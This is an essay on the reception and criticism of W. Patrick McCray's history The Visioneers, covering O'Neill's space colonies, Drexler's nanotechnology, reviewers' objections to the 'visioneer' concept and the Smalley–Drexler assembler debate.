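# The Reception and Criticism of W. Patrick McCray's The Visioneers

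## What does The Visioneers argue?

*The Visioneers*, by W. Patrick McCray, is a history of two American campaigns for technologies that have not been built. In the 1970s Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, campaigned for large human settlements in orbit. From the 1980s K. Eric Drexler, who had worked for O'Neill as a student, campaigned for molecular nanotechnology, meaning programmable machines that would build products atom by atom. McCray is a historian of science and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Princeton University Press released the book in late 2012, with a 2013 publication date and the subtitle *How a Group of Elite Scientists Pursued Space Colonies, Nanotechnologies, and a Limitless Future*.

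McCray had already written books on giant telescopes and on the amateurs who tracked the first satellites. His article *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005) examined how US nanotechnology policy was made, so he knew the official version of the field before he wrote about Drexler, whom it left out. In the book he argues that O'Neill and Drexler shaped the technology that did arrive, and that a history of innovation confined to universities, companies and investors misses people like them.

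### Three tests for a visioneer

McCray made the word "visioneer" from "visionary" and "engineer". He thought "futurist" was too broad, according to Technology Liberation Front (2013), a technology-policy blog. Many futurists in the 1970s earned good money from forecasts but never designed anything. In *California Dreamin'*, an essay he wrote before the book came out, McCray distinguishes his subjects from such "armchair futurists" because his subjects carried out research and engineering studies.

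He gives a compact definition in *W. Patrick McCray's "The Visioneers"* (2012), a short piece for a blog on which authors discuss page 99 of their books. It amounts to three tests:

- A visioneer has a broad vision of a society that technology has changed. Imagining "a faster airplane or a new electronic gadget" does not count.
- A visioneer does detailed technical work towards that vision.
- A visioneer promotes the idea to the public and to policy makers, and builds a community of supporters and patrons. McCray regards this as another form of engineering.

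His historical examples are Nikola Tesla in the 1890s, with the wireless transmission of electricity; Wernher von Braun in the 1930s, with rockets and human spaceflight; and Doug Engelbart in the 1960s, with new ways for people to work with computers. In the California essay he adds Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Elsewhere McCray suggests Elon Musk as another example, citing his physics degree and his expansive view of what new technology could do to the economy.

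McCray's visioneers mostly work outside the usual system of grants and peer review, with money from entrepreneurs, foundations and curious citizens, and most of them fall short. But a visioneer doesn't have to be poor or fail. Von Braun counts as one, though the German army paid for his rockets and they flew.

Much of what visioneers do is what Drexler called "exploratory engineering", the design of things that nobody can yet build. McCray says their main question is "is it possible?", well ahead of whether anyone needs the thing or could sell it. They also expect to see the results. McCray told Cooper (2013), in *Interstellar Visioneers*, that their horizon is somewhere between two or three years away and two or three hundred. O'Neill told a television interviewer in 1977 that he was assuming people would live in space within his own career. At about the same time, Drexler wrote that he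 probably wouldn't die on this planet.

### The Limits to Growth

McCray presents both campaigns as responses to *The Limits to Growth*, a book the Club of Rome published in 1972. The Club was a group of industrialists, scientists, economists and politicians, formed in the late 1960s, that worried about pollution, overpopulation and scarce resources. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built computer models for the Club of how population, industry, pollution and resource use affected one another, and ran them repeatedly with changed variables. If growth continued, the models ended in a collapse of global society some time in the twenty-first century. The book reported these findings and became a bestseller in more than two dozen languages.

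Scientists and economists attacked the method, but the idea of limits spread far beyond the report. McCray finds it in disaster films, magazine journalism and the speeches of California governor Jerry Brown, who told the state assembly in 1976 that "an era of limits" had begun. Some people concluded that governments would have to regulate population, hold the economy steady and perhaps restrict individual freedom. O'Neill and Drexler disliked that conclusion and thought engineering offered a way to avoid it. Space had room, raw materials and constant sunlight, and control over atoms promised clean manufacturing.

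The dates complicate this claim a little. O'Neill put his founding question to his students in the autumn of 1969, and the MIT study did not begin until the following summer, so the report cannot have given him the idea. It did give him a position to argue against and a public already anxious about the problem he said he could solve. The claim fits Drexler better, since he was still in his teens when the report came out and met O'Neill's proposals as an undergraduate. McCray did not impose the theme in hindsight. *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986), an earlier history of the pro-space movement, also starts its chapter on the space-colony idea with the MIT study.

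### O'Neill and the space colonies

O'Neill was already an established figure. He had changed the way physicists built particle accelerators, and he preferred building machines to analysing data. In the mid-1960s he tried to become a NASA scientist-astronaut but was not selected. In 1969 he began a weekly seminar at Princeton by asking, as a thought experiment, whether the surface of a planet is the right place for an expanding technological civilisation.

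The class decided that it was not. Settlers on Mars would have to overcome the planet's gravity each time they left, whereas a structure floating free in space largely avoids that problem and has constant sunlight. O'Neill then designed settlements in which people would live on the inner surface of a huge cylinder, sphere or wheel, rotating slowly to create an effect like gravity. *Home on Lagrange*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode that includes an interview with McCray, gives the planned population as 10,000 for the first settlement and up to three million for later ones. The settlers would support themselves financially by collecting solar power and beaming it to Earth.

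Most of the building material would come from the Moon. O'Neill proposed to throw it into space with a "mass driver", an electromagnetic catapult, and he and his colleagues built a working model. He estimated that the first colony would cost about $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for Apollo. McCray accepts that the mass driver broke no law of physics, but notes that O'Neill took for granted a lunar outpost, better superconducting wire, enough public support and NASA's own long-term forecasts, which included a space shuttle that would fly every week.

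Journals rejected O'Neill's paper "The Colonization of Space" for some time. His prospects improved in May 1974, when he held a small meeting at Princeton on manufacturing in space and *The New York Times* reported it on the front page. *Physics Today* published the paper that September. The next summer O'Neill and thirty others spent weeks on a fuller study with Stanford University and NASA's Ames Research Center, and NASA paid for further studies at Ames. He testified before Congress, appeared on Johnny Carson's talk show and in 1977 published *The High Frontier*, a popular book that won a national prize for science writing.

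By then O'Neill had a movement. Keith and Carolyn Henson (McCray calls her Carolyn Meinel) had founded the L5 Society in Tucson, Arizona, in 1975 to promote his colonies. It was named after the fifth Lagrange point, where O'Neill wanted to build because an object there stays put relative to the Earth and the Moon. The society never had more than about 5,000 members. More than two-thirds of them were under thirty-five, most were single men and about 70 per cent had degrees. They lobbied Congress and NASA and published a monthly newsletter. By 1980 there were dozens of pro-space groups, which together claimed some 40,000 members.

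Official support, by contrast, fell. McCray and the podcast's producers date the peak of mainstream interest to 1977, when O'Neill appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes*. The shuttle flew far less often than NASA had promised, the agency grew more cautious, and the government declined to pay for the colonies. O'Neill had founded the Space Studies Institute in 1977 to continue research with private donations. In the early 1980s the wider movement split over whether the military should have a place in space. O'Neill died in 1992.

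McCray asks his readers to judge all this by what people knew at the time. He gave 99% Invisible the example of asking someone in the street in 1975 which was more likely, a Moon base followed by colonies in space or no return to the Moon for at least half a century. He thinks most people would have picked the colonies.

### Brand, Leary and *Omni*

O'Neill's ideas reached the public through people he had not chosen, and a good part of the book is about them. The most useful to him was Stewart Brand, a leading figure of the Californian counterculture, whose Point Foundation helped to pay for the 1974 meeting. Brand then published a long argument over space colonies in his magazine, *CoEvolution Quarterly*. Some readers saw the colonies as a new kind of rural commune. Others, who believed in small-scale technology, were appalled, and some of Brand's friends condemned the idea. He tried to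 look neutral in print, but after visiting the first space shuttle he wrote in his diary, "get with the program or stick to your spinning wheel."

Brand also arranged meetings between O'Neill and Governor Brown. In August 1977, about a year after his speech on limits, Brown told the first California Space Day that space colonies were "not a question of whether—only when and how". In *Calling Governor Moonbeam?* (2013), a post on his blog, McCray traces the ideas in the Space Day speech directly to O'Neill, including the solar power satellites. He also describes the laid-off workers outside, holding signs that read "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space."

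Timothy Leary, the former Harvard psychologist and advocate of LSD, was a liability to O'Neill. Leary became interested in space while in prison on drug charges. After his release in 1976 he toured with a programme called SMI²LE, for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension, and dropped O'Neill's name at almost every opportunity. O'Neill, who was trying to persuade Congress to take him seriously, kept his distance. McCray uses Leary to show the limits of his definition. Leary had a sweeping vision and a following, but he did no design or technical work, so he was "no visioneer". The episode also shows how a successful promoter loses control of the idea, a problem that recurs throughout the book.

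The Science History Institute's *A Future without Limits* notes that McCray devotes a chapter to *Omni*, a glossy monthly of science and science fiction that began in 1978. The magazine brought together enthusiasts for space, nanotechnology and life extension, who were often the same people. It also had close ties to O'Neill, who wrote for it and was interviewed in it by Monte Davis in 1979. *From the SSI vault… Life on The High Frontier* (Smith, 2017) adds that *Omni*'s president, Kathy Keeton, sat on the advisory board of O'Neill's institute. McCray argues that the magazine helps explain how an audience for space colonies could become an audience for nanotechnology.

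### Drexler and nanotechnology

Drexler himself made the same move. Born in California in 1955, he worked as O'Neill's research assistant while an undergraduate at MIT, helped with the mass driver and organised for the L5 Society. Between 1975 and 1982 he published on asteroid mining and solar sails. By the end of the 1970s, though, advances in microelectronics and protein engineering had turned his attention to the very small.

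Drexler set out the idea in 1981, in a paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He proposed that chemists would first learn to design protein molecules, then use them to make devices of molecular size. Those devices would build a second generation of machines, which could make "devices and materials to complex atomic specifications". Chip makers carve circuits out of larger pieces of material, whereas Drexler wanted to build from the bottom up, positioning every atom. He asked readers to treat the paper like early theoretical work on computers, which had established what computers could do without predicting any particular hardware.

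*Engines of Creation* (1986) brought Drexler's ideas to the general public, and also covered artificial intelligence, space travel and the repair of frozen human bodies. In the same year Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to promote nanotechnology and prepare for its effects. They recruited first from pro-space groups but, having watched those groups closely, did not want another mass movement. Money and members came from Silicon Valley. John Walker, whose company Autodesk made design software, became a patron after reading *Engines*, partly because he expected that anyone designing with atoms would need such software. Peterson thought nanotechnology appealed to programmers because they were used to controlling discrete things and liked the thought of handling atoms the way they handled bits.

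Most chemists and physicists were unenthusiastic about Drexler's ideas. McCray describes his early writings as long on enthusiasm and short on scientific detail, and one Stanford engineering professor said in 1991 that Drexler was "too far out" to take seriously. Drexler supplied the detail in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book about building with molecules. The Association of American Publishers named it the year's best book in computer science, an odd category for the subject but one that reflected where Drexler had support. That June he testified on molecular nanotechnology before a Senate subcommittee. McCray emphasizes the order of events. O'Neill had two decades of respected physics behind him when he became a celebrity, while Drexler published most of his research after his popular book, which scientists tend to hold against a person.

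Lane and Kalil (2005) record that President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 with a proposal to raise federal spending from $270 million to $495 million in a year. Congress put the programme into law in 2003. It supported chemistry and materials science at very small scales, but not Drexler's assemblers, and its planners largely ignored him. By then the chemist Richard Smalley had become his best-known opponent. Drexler, like O'Neill, had lost control of his own idea. McCray told Cooper that O'Neill accepted this more calmly, and that more was at stake in nanotechnology, "i.e. real funding".

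### The technological ecosystem

McCray's case that these were "not failed futures" is easier to follow for space than for nanotechnology, because he can name people who connected the early ideas to later work. James Bennett, a student inspired by O'Neill's ideas, moved to California, joined the L5 Society and started rocket companies. Motor technology from one of them was used in SpaceShipOne, which in 2004 made the first privately funded human spaceflight. Bennett also helped to launch Foresight. The claim is looser for Drexler, whom McCray credits with introducing the public to nanotechnology and stirring interest among policy makers. McCray concedes that thousands of researchers would probably be doing the same work without Drexler, though it might have another name or lack a common agenda.

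After some pages on transhumanism and the Singularity, the book closes by comparing innovation to an ecosystem. Universities, big companies, investors and patent lawyers are its prominent inhabitants, and visioneers live in the gaps between them. McCray does not claim that visioneers are usually right. In Leachman's *UC Santa Barbara History Professor's Book Elucidates, Celebrates 'Visioneers'* (2013), a university news article, he remarks that they swing for a grand slam when hitting singles might serve society better. He values them because they "help set the boundaries of what might be possible", and mainstream scientists then have to respond, either by explaining why an idea cannot work or by "walking to the fenceline to see what they can do".

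## How did reviewers and prize juries judge the book and its idea of the "visioneer"?

*The Visioneers* won two prizes, one from a society for people who work on spaceflight and one from historians of science. The American Astronautical Society announced in late November 2013 that the book had won its 2012 Emme Award. According to the UCSB Department of History's *Professor McCray wins Emme; elected APS Fellow* (2014), the award goes to books that advance public understanding of astronautics, judged on originality, scholarship and readability.

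The History of Science Society then awarded the book its Watson Davis and Helen Miles Davis Prize, which McCray received in Chicago on 8 November 2014. According to UC Santa Barbara's *A Visionary Accomplishment* (2014), the prize honors books that are useful in undergraduate teaching or promote public understanding of the history of science. The committee praised McCray's deep research, his lucid prose and how he connected science and technology with business, politics and popular culture. In another passage, included in the UCSB Department of History's *Prof. McCray's The Visioneers Wins Another Prize* (2014), the committee drew the lesson that "nothing ages so quickly as the future".

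Both prizes reward writing for people outside the field. They are good evidence that specialists thought the research sound and the book readable, but weaker evidence of what specialists thought of the "visioneer" concept, since the excerpts the university published from the Davis committee's reasons don't mention visioneers.

McCray (2014) notes in *Science (and Science History) for the Public* that the previous Davis Prize winner, David Kaiser's *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, has some of the same characters. He jokes that the society's initials might now stand for "Hippie Studies Society". Watson Davis himself was a professional populariser who ran Science Service, a non-profit news agency, from 1933 to 1966. The agency had to interest newspaper editors without offending scientists who cared about accuracy. McCray compares its work with that of *Omni*, which also brought science to a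 wide audience but mixed it with the paranormal.

### Research, prose and science

Reviewers largely shared the juries' opinion of the research. Kenrick Vezina, in Foreword Reviews, called the book "extremely edifying and well-researched", and Roger Malina, in the journal *Leonardo*, praised McCray's use of interviews and archives.

They were less sure about the prose. Vezina found it readable but academic. He objected most to the introduction, where McCray states his thesis and explains how each part of the book will support it, and wished the book had gone straight to O'Neill. Ryder Miller (2013), in the literary magazine *Rain Taxi*, thought the material "dryly presented", though he expected readers to learn a great deal from it. He also missed the action and tension of science fiction, which is a hard standard for a work of history. The Davis committee was presumably comparing the book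 with other histories of science, so its description of the book as "lucid" doesn't necessarily contradict Miller's criticism.

Reviewers disagreed more sharply about McCray's coverage of *Omni* magazine. The Science History Institute's reviewer, in its magazine *Distillations*, thought the *Omni* chapter was the best in the book and admired the parallels McCray drew between O'Neill's and Drexler's struggles to keep control of their ideas. Brian Clegg, a science writer who reviewed the book for the Popular Science site, thought McCray spent far too long on *Omni*. He gave the book three stars, complaining mainly that it is a social history with so little about the science that readers finish it without a detailed grasp of what O'Neill and Drexler were proposing.

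Clegg conceded that McCray had announced this choice early on, so he was partly judging the book against an aim McCray didn't have. But the complaint is more serious than Clegg suggested, because detailed technical work is what separates a visioneer from an armchair futurist. A reader who can't follow that work has to take McCray's word that his two main figures qualify. Cooper, who edited the magazine *Astronomy Now*, had the opposite impression and called the book "equally about science and personalities", perhaps because he needed less explained to him.

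Clegg also accused McCray of a "blooper" for writing that designing a space colony, unlike time travel, violated no obvious physical laws. Clegg answered that time travel violates none either, and recommended his own book, *How to Build a Time Machine*. The objection doesn't affect O'Neill's designs. Clegg is right about travel into the future, which relativity allows because a fast-moving clock runs slow, but physicists haven't settled whether anyone could travel into the past.

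Two shorter reviews accepted the book's emphasis. *Library Journal* recommended it to readers interested in the history of science, but warned that McCray concentrates on public relations and doesn't provide a history of either field. Sid Perkins, in *Science News*, mostly summarised the book, but he highlighted one of McCray's cautions, that a vision of future technology is of little use without equally inventive ideas about society and the economy.

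In his *Times Higher Education* review, *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, Turney (2013) found the book's two halves uneven. He thought the O'Neill material was stronger and an important part of the story of how optimism about technology survived a gloomy decade. The later part of Drexler's story was recent, already familiar to anyone who followed nanotechnology, and unfinished, since Drexler had a new book, *Radical Abundance*, in press. Turney still thought the pairing worked well and welcomed an up-to-date summary of Drexler's career.

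The warmest reviews came from space enthusiasts. Cooper called the book "an essential read" for anyone who wants to build a better future, and drew lessons from it for people who hope to travel to other stars. Charlene Brusso (2013) praised it in *Ad Astra*, the magazine of the National Space Society, which formed in 1987 when the L5 Society merged with another group, so the book was partly about the magazine's own readers. Brusso read the book as an explanation of how the pessimism of the early 1970s gave way to the optimism of the 1980s, and credited the change to a handful of charismatic visioneers. That gives them too much credit, since mainstream interest in O'Neill's colonies had peaked by 1977 and most chemists and physicists were unenthusiastic about Drexler's ideas.

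The academic journals *Isis* and *The British Journal for the History of Science* also reviewed the book in 2014. Peder Roberts wrote the review for the British journal.

### A "fuzzy" category

Turney liked the pairing of O'Neill and Drexler more than the category of "visioneer", which he called "fuzzy". He wasn't convinced that the visioneer was a new kind of actor, because the two men had such different careers and other possible visioneers were different again. He found it easy to think of candidates, "but perhaps too easy". Large technologies, he argued, need people who have the occasional visionary moment, people with a lifelong obsession and people who do a lot of routine research.

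The definition requires both technical work and promotion. Leary is excluded for lack of technical work, and Miller quotes a passage that excludes a designer who did not try to popularise his ideas, build a large community of supporters or interest policy makers.

McCray has since loosened his definition of a visioneer, though. Audiences on his 2013 book tour most often asked who counts as a visioneer today, and he always answered Elon Musk. In *Elon Musk, Visioneer?*, McCray (2015) asked for "technical chops", usually with a degree in science or engineering, whereas his earlier definition had required research towards the vision itself. He also allowed the wider audience to be investors. Many founders of technology companies would qualify by that standard, which is close to what worried Turney. Musk hardly needs the weaker tests, because his company builds rockets and he has campaigned publicly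 for settling Mars.

### Applying the tests

McCray built the category around O'Neill, who fits it best. Vezina quotes O'Neill calling himself a romantic and an idealist but also a practical man of physics and engineering, a line McCray treats as a neat summary of the type. O'Neill had the social vision, the mass driver and the NASA studies, and he took his case to Congress and the public. Only his community-building fits the definition less neatly. He founded the Space Studies Institute, but the Hensons founded the L5 Society, and he had mixed feelings about the young enthusiasts who joined the cause.

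Drexler passes too, provided that the second test requires detailed technical work but not correct work. If the work had to be correct, nobody could classify Drexler without first settling his dispute with Richard Smalley over whether assemblers are chemically possible. Cooper preferred a stricter rule, that visioneers "have to be able to build things". His examples were O'Neill's mass driver and the biologist Craig Venter, who made a cell with a synthetic genome. Drexler helped with the mass driver, but his case for nanotechnology rests on designs and calculations, so it would be unclear whether he meets Cooper's rule. McCray's looser test fits exploratory engineering better.

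Turney was right that the two men differed, and McCray himself has described one difference. O'Neill's plans needed something like another Apollo programme, while Drexler, whose politics were libertarian in the late 1980s, thought nanotechnology might be too dangerous for a government to develop. This doesn't damage the definition, because a visioneer has to look for patrons but they can be of any kind.

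Doug Engelbart is a harder case. Turney brought him up because nearly all his ideas are now part of everyday technology, which makes him seem very unlike O'Neill or Drexler. Success alone doesn't disqualify him, since Wernher von Braun also succeeded. Engelbart also passes the first two tests, because he wanted computers to help people with problems too complex to handle unaided, and his laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute built the mouse and an early system of linked documents.

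The definition requires promotion but doesn't specify how wide the audience must be, as it should. Engelbart gave his most famous presentation, in 1968, to a hall full of computer specialists, and much of his money came from government research agencies. He had a professional following, but nothing like O'Neill's public one. If that is enough, the head of any ambitious laboratory with a good demonstration might be a visioneer, and if it isn't, one of McCray's own examples doesn't meet the definition.

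### Who gets left out

The historian Cyrus Mody raised a different problem in *Nature* in January 2013, in a review that Keith Henson, a co-founder of the L5 Society, reposted in full to a mailing list as *For your amusement* (2013). Mody found McCray's argument about the technological ecosystem compelling but thought McCray applied it to only one side. As the subtitle implies, visioneers are people who promise a limitless future. Experts who popularise a future of scarcity apparently don't count, and Mody gave Jay Forrester and the biologist Barry Commoner as examples. He also thought McCray was less sceptical of his visioneers than of their opponents.

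Forrester is a good test of the idea of the "visioneer" because he did both technical work and promotion. He was an MIT engineer who had led the development of an early digital computer before he invented system dynamics, the modelling method behind *The Limits to Growth*. He built a model of the whole world himself and described it in *World Dynamics* (1971). In 1970 he presented his ideas about social systems to a congressional subcommittee, and the Club of Rome became his patron.

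Whether Forrester passes the first test depends on how one reads it. If the technology itself has to transform society, he probably fails, because his models pointed towards restraint. But he also believed that people have poor intuitions about complex social systems, and that governments should use computer models to choose their policies. That is a broad vision of how a technology could change society, and he worked on that technology.

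The word "expansive" excludes him. In the page 99 piece, McCray (2012) introduces visioneers as people with a vision of "an expansive future", and he used the word again when he wrote about Musk. But his summary of the definition omits it and requires only that the future be "radically changed by technology". So Mody had identified a real condition, which appears in McCray's subtitle and descriptions but not in his tests. Commoner is a less convincing example. His case rested more on criticism of existing technologies than on designs of his own, so the engineering test might exclude him anyway.

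Visioneers must also expect to see the results themselves. Cooper saw that this was a problem for his own readers, few of whom can expect to see a starship leave, and wondered whether interstellar travel needs "a different breed of visioneer".

Leaving out Forrester is a problem for both McCray's definition of "visioneer" and his conclusion. He applies the word to Tesla and von Braun, who worked decades before *The Limits to Growth*, so he means a general type and needs a reason to include only optimists. If the word covered only engineers who rejected that book, their shared belief in expansion would be reason enough. McCray values visioneers because they help set the boundaries of what people think possible, but Forrester's group did that too, and O'Neill and Drexler spent years arguing against the limits it proposed. Malina suggested one remedy in passing when he called some advocates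 of sustainable development "counter-visioneers", although one of his examples was the singer Bono, who would not meet the engineering requirement.

Audiences on the book tour also often asked McCray where the women and people of colour were in his story. He has written that this was always an uncomfortable moment. He would explain that there weren't many because of larger failures in society, but he found his own answer unsatisfying. He also pointed out that O'Neill, Drexler and Musk were all white men from elite universities.

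The definition probably adds to the problem because it requires both technical work and access to patrons and policy makers, which favours people whom universities, investors and politicians already took seriously. Carolyn Henson and Christine Peterson helped to found the organisations behind the two campaigns, but the book's two central visioneers are the men whose designs those organisations promoted.

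### From visioneers to visioneering

Some later scholars kept the word but no longer focused on individuals. *A Brief History of a Short Hype*, the introduction to a 2017 special section of the journal *NanoEthics*, grew out of a conference session in Trento in November 2015. The section's editors belonged to a research project on technological visions in Karlsruhe, Germany. They treat Ray Kurzweil as a prototype of the visioneer because he advertises the future he describes and also works as an engineer and entrepreneur to bring it about. But they think it more useful to study visioneering as an activity, asking who does it, how they do it and what future they are promoting. Politicians, journalists, companies, ministries and funding programmes can all take part, even if they are not trying to change technology.

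The editors wanted to fill a gap in science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how people make, accept and contest scientific knowledge and technologies. Sheila Jasanoff, a leading STS scholar, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision of a desirable future that a community shares and its institutions support. Such a vision may start with one person, and visioneering would then be the work of trying to turn that private vision into a shared one.

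This approach makes responsibility harder to assign. The philosopher Laura Cabrera had argued that visioneers may carry a special moral responsibility because they can influence research agendas, policy and social values. The *NanoEthics* editors don't want to give up the idea of individual responsibility, but they point out that it is hard to trace. If the fear of "grey goo", runaway machines that consume everything, turned the public against a technology, the person who first described the machines would be only one of the causes.

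The wider version resolves several of the objections. Nobody has to decide whether Engelbart had a large enough public, and Forrester plainly did some visioneering. But it makes Turney's complaint worse, since a ministry or a newspaper can now qualify. It also drops the clearest part of McCray's definition, the requirement that someone who promotes a future should also have worked on the engineering.

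## Was McCray too sympathetic or too critical toward O'Neill and Drexler?

Most reviewers who questioned McCray's fairness thought he was too kind to O'Neill and Drexler, and none called the book hostile. Turney had doubts about the word "visioneer" but did not complain of bias in either direction.

Mody (2013) made the most specific charge in *Limits be damned*, his largely admiring review for *Nature*. He thought McCray sometimes treated his visioneers "less critically than their foils". For example, McCray says that experts "refuted" *The Limits to Growth*, but that Richard Smalley and Drexler largely talked past one another when Smalley made a chemical case against Drexler's assemblers. Mody considered the arguments against O'Neill and Drexler just as damning as those against *The Limits to Growth*.

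Cooper, who admired the book, noticed the same tone. When a reader objected that Cooper's review portrayed the visioneers as good and the Club of Rome as bad, Cooper answered that McCray's book took that tone.

"Refuted" is too strong. Mody accepted that much of the criticism of the 1972 computer models was justified, because they made too little allowance for new technology easing shortages, at least in the near term. But that is a flaw in the method, and the models predicted a collapse some time in the twenty-first century, so nobody writing in 2012 could know that it wouldn't happen. McCray was more careful in *California Dreamin'*, where he wrote only that scientists and economists had "roundly criticized" the report's methodology.

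### The dispute over assemblers

The other half of Mody's comparison depends on what Smalley and Drexler said to each other. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and credited it with starting his interest in nanotechnology. By 2001 he had decided that assemblers were impossible, and he explained why in *Scientific American*. An assembler, he argued, would need "fingers" to hold the atoms it was working on. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so enough of them to control a reaction would not fit into the space where the reaction happens. They would also be sticky, because the atoms they held would bond to them and could not be released.

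In April 2003 Drexler answered with an open letter on the Foresight Institute's website. That December *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three further letters, in a feature introduced by *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003). Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man and said he had never proposed picking up single atoms. His assemblers, he explained, would hold reactive molecules in the right position and leave the bonding to ordinary chemistry. They would need no fingers, just as enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, need none.

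Smalley took the mention of enzymes as a description of how an assembler would work. He replied that enzymes need water, so an assembler that used them could not make anything unstable in water. Living things cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, and without such materials nobody could build a laser or a computer memory. If Drexler meant to do without water, he was relying on a large area of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries, and Smalley asked him to explain it.

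In his reply, Drexler described a factory in which computers would control the machinery, conveyors would carry parts, and positioning devices would join small parts into larger ones. It would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming nanobots. At the smallest scale, a device would bring two reactive molecules together at a chosen place and angle. Molecules in a liquid collide at random, which produces unwanted reactions. Drexler argued that a machine would prevent most of these by keeping the wrong molecules apart. With well-chosen ingredients, he said, it could carry out a million or more steps a second, as reliably as a computer's switches operate. He referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the calculations. He didn't think anyone could build the factory yet, because researchers would first have to make molecular machines that worked in liquid and then use those to gain more control.

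Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because so many atoms have to move in the right way at once. He argued that guiding them takes something much like an enzyme, which needs a liquid to work in. He had never seen a convincing argument that position alone could control more than a very short list of reactions. He ended by accusing Drexler and his supporters of frightening children. He had given a talk to about 700 Houston-area pupils, hundreds of whom had written essays on nanotechnology beforehand. Nearly half of the 30 best essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

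McCray's phrase fairly describes much of the exchange between Smalley and Drexler. Smalley spent most of a letter on enzymes that Drexler had mentioned only as a comparison, and Drexler answered questions about chemistry by describing conveyors. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, which favoured Drexler, also described the two men as seeming to talk past each other.

But Drexler and Smalley did disagree directly on one question, how many reactions a machine can control by position alone. Drexler thought there were enough to run a factory, and Smalley thought there were hardly any. Drexler's whole programme depends on the answer, but a reader told only that the two men talked past each other won't know that.

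Mody overstated his side too. Smalley had made a strong demand for evidence, but he had not proved that assemblers were impossible. One of his closing arguments was poor, because he took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him. Drexler had calculations but no working device, and the exchange left the question open.

McCray also examined the dispute in more depth than Mody's quotation suggests. According to Malina, he presents it as a clash between two ideas of science. Drexler regarded his computer models as a theory that critics were welcome to test and refute, an approach Malina associates with the philosopher Karl Popper. Smalley and his colleagues extended established chemistry a little at a time. The letters support this reading, since each man thought the other had the burden of proof. Drexler wrote that a thoughtful observer might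 suspect nobody had found a valid criticism of his work, while Smalley complained that Drexler had never shown it would succeed.

McCray was gentler with Drexler than Mody wanted, but he did not take Drexler's side, and Drexler's allies would not have chosen his even-handed version. *MIT Technology Review* described an angry conference speech in which Drexler insisted there was "no controversy" over who was right. In Foresight's account of Drexler's exchange of letters with Smalley, Smalley gave way on enzyme-like tools and then made a mistake about water.

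### The rule of symmetry

Mody called McCray's argument about visioneers "asymmetrically deployed", a phrase with a particular meaning in science and technology studies. The sociologist David Bloor set out a rule of symmetry for the field in 1976. He wanted historians to explain accepted and rejected claims by the same kinds of cause, including evidence, training, interests and money, rather than attributing one theory's acceptance to good evidence and another's rejection to politics or prejudice. A historian can follow this rule without thinking that every claim is equally true.

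In *California Dreamin'*, McCray breaks the rule on a small scale by giving scientific reasons for the trouble *Limits* ran into but social reasons for Drexler's. He reports that experts objected to the methods behind *Limits*. He does say that Drexler's early writings were short on scientific detail, but he blames the controversy over Drexler on the publicity and the fact that Drexler did no traditional laboratory research, and doesn't mention the chemistry in that passage.

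McCray could have treated the two cases equally by calling Drexler's ideas refuted as well, and Mody's phrase "equally damning" suggests that Mody would have liked that. Or McCray could have written about the critics of *Limits* as he wrote about Smalley, as one side of an argument between people with different standards of proof. The second remedy is closer to Bloor's rule and would have been more accurate, since neither question was settled.

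### Climate change

Mody's other complaint was that some of the visioneers' ideas had contributed to inaction on climate change. In his view, they promised an "impossibly easy, sacrifice-free, small-government path" to a future without limits, so people paid less attention to remedies that were politically difficult and depended less on technology. He also blamed the mistakes in the first edition of *Limits*, and the ferocious reaction to it, for distorting how people think about the limits they now face.

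Mody did not name a policy that anyone had delayed because of a visioneer, and he could hardly have proved the point in a short review. His description also fits O'Neill badly, since O'Neill's first colony would have cost tens of billions of dollars and he wanted it to supply the Earth with solar power. The charge is more believable as a criticism of a general habit of waiting for technical solutions. Readers could find a warning against that habit in the book itself. Peter Rogerson, who reviewed it for the Pelicanist blog, had disliked space colonies since the 1970s and took from McCray's history a caution about "grandiose dreams of technological fixes", though he was sorry that hardly anyone had such dreams any more.

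### Funding and access

The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at McCray's own university funded his research through a grant from the US National Science Foundation. The centre was part of the federal nanotechnology effort, which by Malina's figures had spent over $350 million studying how nanotechnology enters society. Malina therefore called McCray an "embedded historian", well informed but inevitably a participant. He recommended the book and did not say that McCray's involvement had harmed it. He also mentioned that he had first met McCray at one of the centre's workshops.

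The funding doesn't explain the leniency that Mody complained about. If it had influenced McCray, he would probably have favoured the official programme, whose planners had largely ignored Drexler. Instead, he put Drexler back into the programme's history.

Access to the people and their papers is a more likely explanation. McCray probably wrote *My Visit to the Foresight Institute*, an unsigned post on a blog about the centre's work. The writer had gone to interview Christine Peterson and look through about thirty boxes of material. The staff were very welcoming, and the writer found articles and lectures by Peterson and Drexler that would otherwise have been hard to find. Foresight also had two full file drawers of press clippings going back to 1986, from which the writer concluded that press coverage had prepared the ground for the government's programme.

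That is a good reason to include Drexler in the history of nanotechnology. But Foresight had collected the clippings, which were about Foresight, Drexler and the field they promoted. They show how much attention Drexler received and are a poor guide to his influence. Historians of small movements often have this problem, because the movement has kept most of the evidence.

### "Failed futures"

In a May 2013 article for the university, Leachman, who was publicising a colleague's work, calls the book a history of the visioneers and "an homage" to them. McCray says in the article that the futures O'Neill and Drexler imagined "are not failed futures", because they influenced the present.

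In *The Conquest of the Future*, his review for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Brian Doherty objected that it was too early to speak of "failed futures", a phrase he attributed to McCray, because neither O'Neill's story nor Drexler's was over. The disagreement is partly about the word "failed". McCray was defending the influence that the two campaigns had already had, while Doherty thought that people might still build the space colonies and the molecular machines.

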